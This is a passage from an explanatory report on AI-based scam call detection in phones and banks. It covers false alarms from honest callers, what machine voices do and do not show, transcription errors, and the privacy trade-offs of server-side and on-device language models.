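Debt collectors are probably the hardest honest callers to tell from scammers. A collector greets the customer, explains that a bill is overdue, gives a deadline and asks for payment, so the call contains every stage of a scam. The collector may also mention legal action. The false alarms KT has admitted came from calls about billing and payment collection. The main difference is that the debt is real, and the conversation alone can't establish that.

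Real calls from bank fraud teams start with the same stages as scam calls. The caller asks questions to confirm the customer's identity and may want a quick answer, so often only the request at the end distinguishes the call from a scam. The same is true of police summonses like those in *SCRIPTMIND*.

Genuine technical support, like a support scam, can involve dictated web addresses and remote-control software. But customers usually place the genuine calls themselves, and Scam Detection still covered only incoming calls in August 2026, according to Android Authority's *Pixel phones could soon monitor outgoing calls for scams, too* (2026). That limit avoids many false alarms but misses victims who call the number in a fake virus alert or security email.

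Lists of trusted numbers help with all these callers, and KT planned to update its list to reduce false alarms. A more reliable check is to ask the organisation the caller claims to represent. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a feature that checks through a bank's app whether the bank placed the call, and hangs up if it didn't. This check doesn't require identifying the stages of a script and works equally well on human and AI callers, but it covers only participating banks.

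### Honest machine voices

Some honest calls also come from machines, such as the freight negotiators and company voice agents described earlier. Other machines answer calls, including those SK Telecom uses in its customer centres, according to Asia Business Daily's *Improved Customer Service Quality with AI*. Google's Call Screen can question unknown callers on the user's behalf.

How much a machine voice suggests fraud depends on how often each group uses one:

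ratio = share of scams with a machine voice ÷ share of honest calls with a machine voice

Suppose that 20% of scams and 5% of honest calls have a machine voice. A machine voice is then four times as common in scams as in honest calls, so it is some evidence of fraud. But among the 10,000 calls in the earlier example, 10 scammers and about 498 honest callers would have machine voices. If every machine voice were flagged, about 98% of the flagged calls would be honest, and 40 of the 50 scams would still be missed. If honest companies adopted machine voices until 20% of honest calls had one, the voice would no longer be evidence of fraud.

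A synthetic voice is stronger evidence of fraud when it doesn't fit who the caller claims to be. A bank may well use one, but a caller who claims to be the user's daughter usually has no honest reason to. LG Uplus presents its detector mainly as a defence against this kind of impersonation.

Checking callers' voices against those of known criminals may work poorly on AI callers. A human scammer has the same voice on every call, but a synthetic voice doesn't belong to any one caller. If a criminal and an honest company used the same stock voice, voice matching could flag the company's calls too.

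### Missed words and late warnings

According to Mobile World Live, KT's software converts speech to text, and a small language model then looks for statements related to fraud. The model can't use words missing from the transcript. In the Android Authority test, the script that failed to trigger an alarm was one where the caller's sentence got cut off and the phone missed part of his request. Such an error matters most when a detector relies on a single request to identify a scam.

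The Turkish test offers some support for using transcripts, since correcting their errors made almost no difference. An alternative is to skip the transcript, as the detector built by Vo and colleagues does. It processed audio faster than real time, but on server hardware with powerful graphics chips, not on a phone. They trained it only to judge complete calls, and suggest that training it for speed would improve its scores early in a call.

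The most cautious policy is to warn only when the caller asks for money. This avoids alarms on honest callers who describe a problem, and the victim can still refuse to pay. But it would miss frauds that ask only for a code or password, like the calls to owners of stolen phones. Warning about those requests too would catch more frauds, but the warning could come after the victim has shared the code or password.

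Phones and banks can still limit the damage after a late warning, and some protections work even if nobody recognises the scam. During calls with unknown numbers, Android stops users from turning off its malware protection or turning on certain powerful settings, according to Sharma. It also hides login fields and payment screens while the user shares the screen.

K Bank, a Korean online bank, uses KT's alerts to delay or block transfers and check with the customer, according to Asia Business Daily's *K Bank Prevents Voice Phishing Damage with AI*. Woori Bank uses LG Uplus's alerts in its monitoring of unusual payments, as Kim (2026) reports in *LG Uplus and Woori Bank Block Voice Phishing*. A weak alarm becomes much stronger evidence of fraud when a bank combines it with other evidence. Suppose an alarm has a 20% chance of being right, and the customer then makes a kind of transfer that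 is ten times as common after scam calls as after falsely flagged ones. The chance of fraud rises to about 71%. The bank could delay that payment without delaying payments from everyone whose phone raised an alarm.

### Privacy and the limits of a phone

Large language models on a company's servers can judge conversations better than small ones on a phone, but the phone has to send them the conversation. Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits All?*, tested whether removing personal details first would solve this privacy problem. They tried their system, MASK, on transcripts of real Chinese calls, using four large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The published scores fit a test of 50 scams and 50 honest calls, and the last column of this table is calculated assuming that split. The ranges cover the four models.

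| What the model received | Personal details removed | Scams caught | Honest calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcript | 0% | 94–96% | 0–4% |
| Transcript with placeholders | 100% | 92–100% | 0–12% |
| Short summary | 90% | 72–78% | 0–2% |
| Keyword counts | 100% | 32–98% | 0–100% |
| Counts of personal details | 100% | 6–16% | 0–62% |

Replacing names, numbers and places with placeholders such as "[NAME]" reduced the models' accuracy only slightly. The models could still follow the story, and their explanations mentioned impersonation, urgency and the way the conversation developed. This is encouraging for detectors that use stages, because removing personal details leaves the stages in place. But a model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its answer, and the researchers didn't test whether shuffling the remarks would change the results.

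The figure of 100% for removed details is also too generous. Wang and colleagues counted the remaining details with the same kinds of tools they had used to find and replace details in the first place, so the count could miss anything the tools had overlooked earlier. Placeholders also leave the rest of the conversation intact, and a conversation about an illness or a divorce can be sensitive even without names.

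Fifty honest calls are too few to show that a detector is ready for ordinary phone lines. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of honest calls would have a 36% chance of flagging none of the 50. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 honest calls with no false alarms.

Running the detector on the phone avoids sending the transcript anywhere. But when Wang and colleagues tried two small models that might fit on a phone, the results were much worse. Gemma 3 flagged about 74% of the honest calls. Qwen3 flagged about 43% when it reasoned before answering. Without that reasoning it flagged only about 10%, but it missed half of the scams. *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone* (2026) found that open models of every size were poor at recognising the structure of a dialogue, which could also be a problem for stage-based detectors.

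The phone companies can reply that they don't use general-purpose models without further training. KT trained its service on more than 25,000 recordings of voice phishing, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Announces 1 Trillion Won Investment*, and LG Uplus used data from the police and the National Forensic Service. *SCRIPTMIND* also found that fine-tuning greatly improved its small models. But without false positive rates from ordinary calls, nobody outside the companies can tell how far the training closed the gap.

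Training the AI raises a separate privacy problem. LG Uplus's live detection keeps call audio on the phone, but in August 2026 the company began asking users to let it collect original call recordings to train its AI, as Park (2026) reports in *LG Uplus's ixi-O to Collect Original Call Audio on a Limited Basis*. It had previously trained only on transcripts. The recordings also include the other person on the call, who may not have agreed to the collection.

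Consent is an even bigger problem when the second speaker is a suspected criminal. South Korean law treats a voiceprint, the set of features that identifies a person's voice, as sensitive data, so analysing one would normally require the scammer's permission. KT introduced its voice matching under a special regulatory trial. Samsung and the National Forensic Service applied for an exemption for a similar service, according to Edaily's *Voiceprint Analysis Even Without the Culprit's Consent* (2026). Stage signatures have a practical advantage because detectors can find them using only the words and their order, without a voiceprint. These detectors still have to process what both people say.
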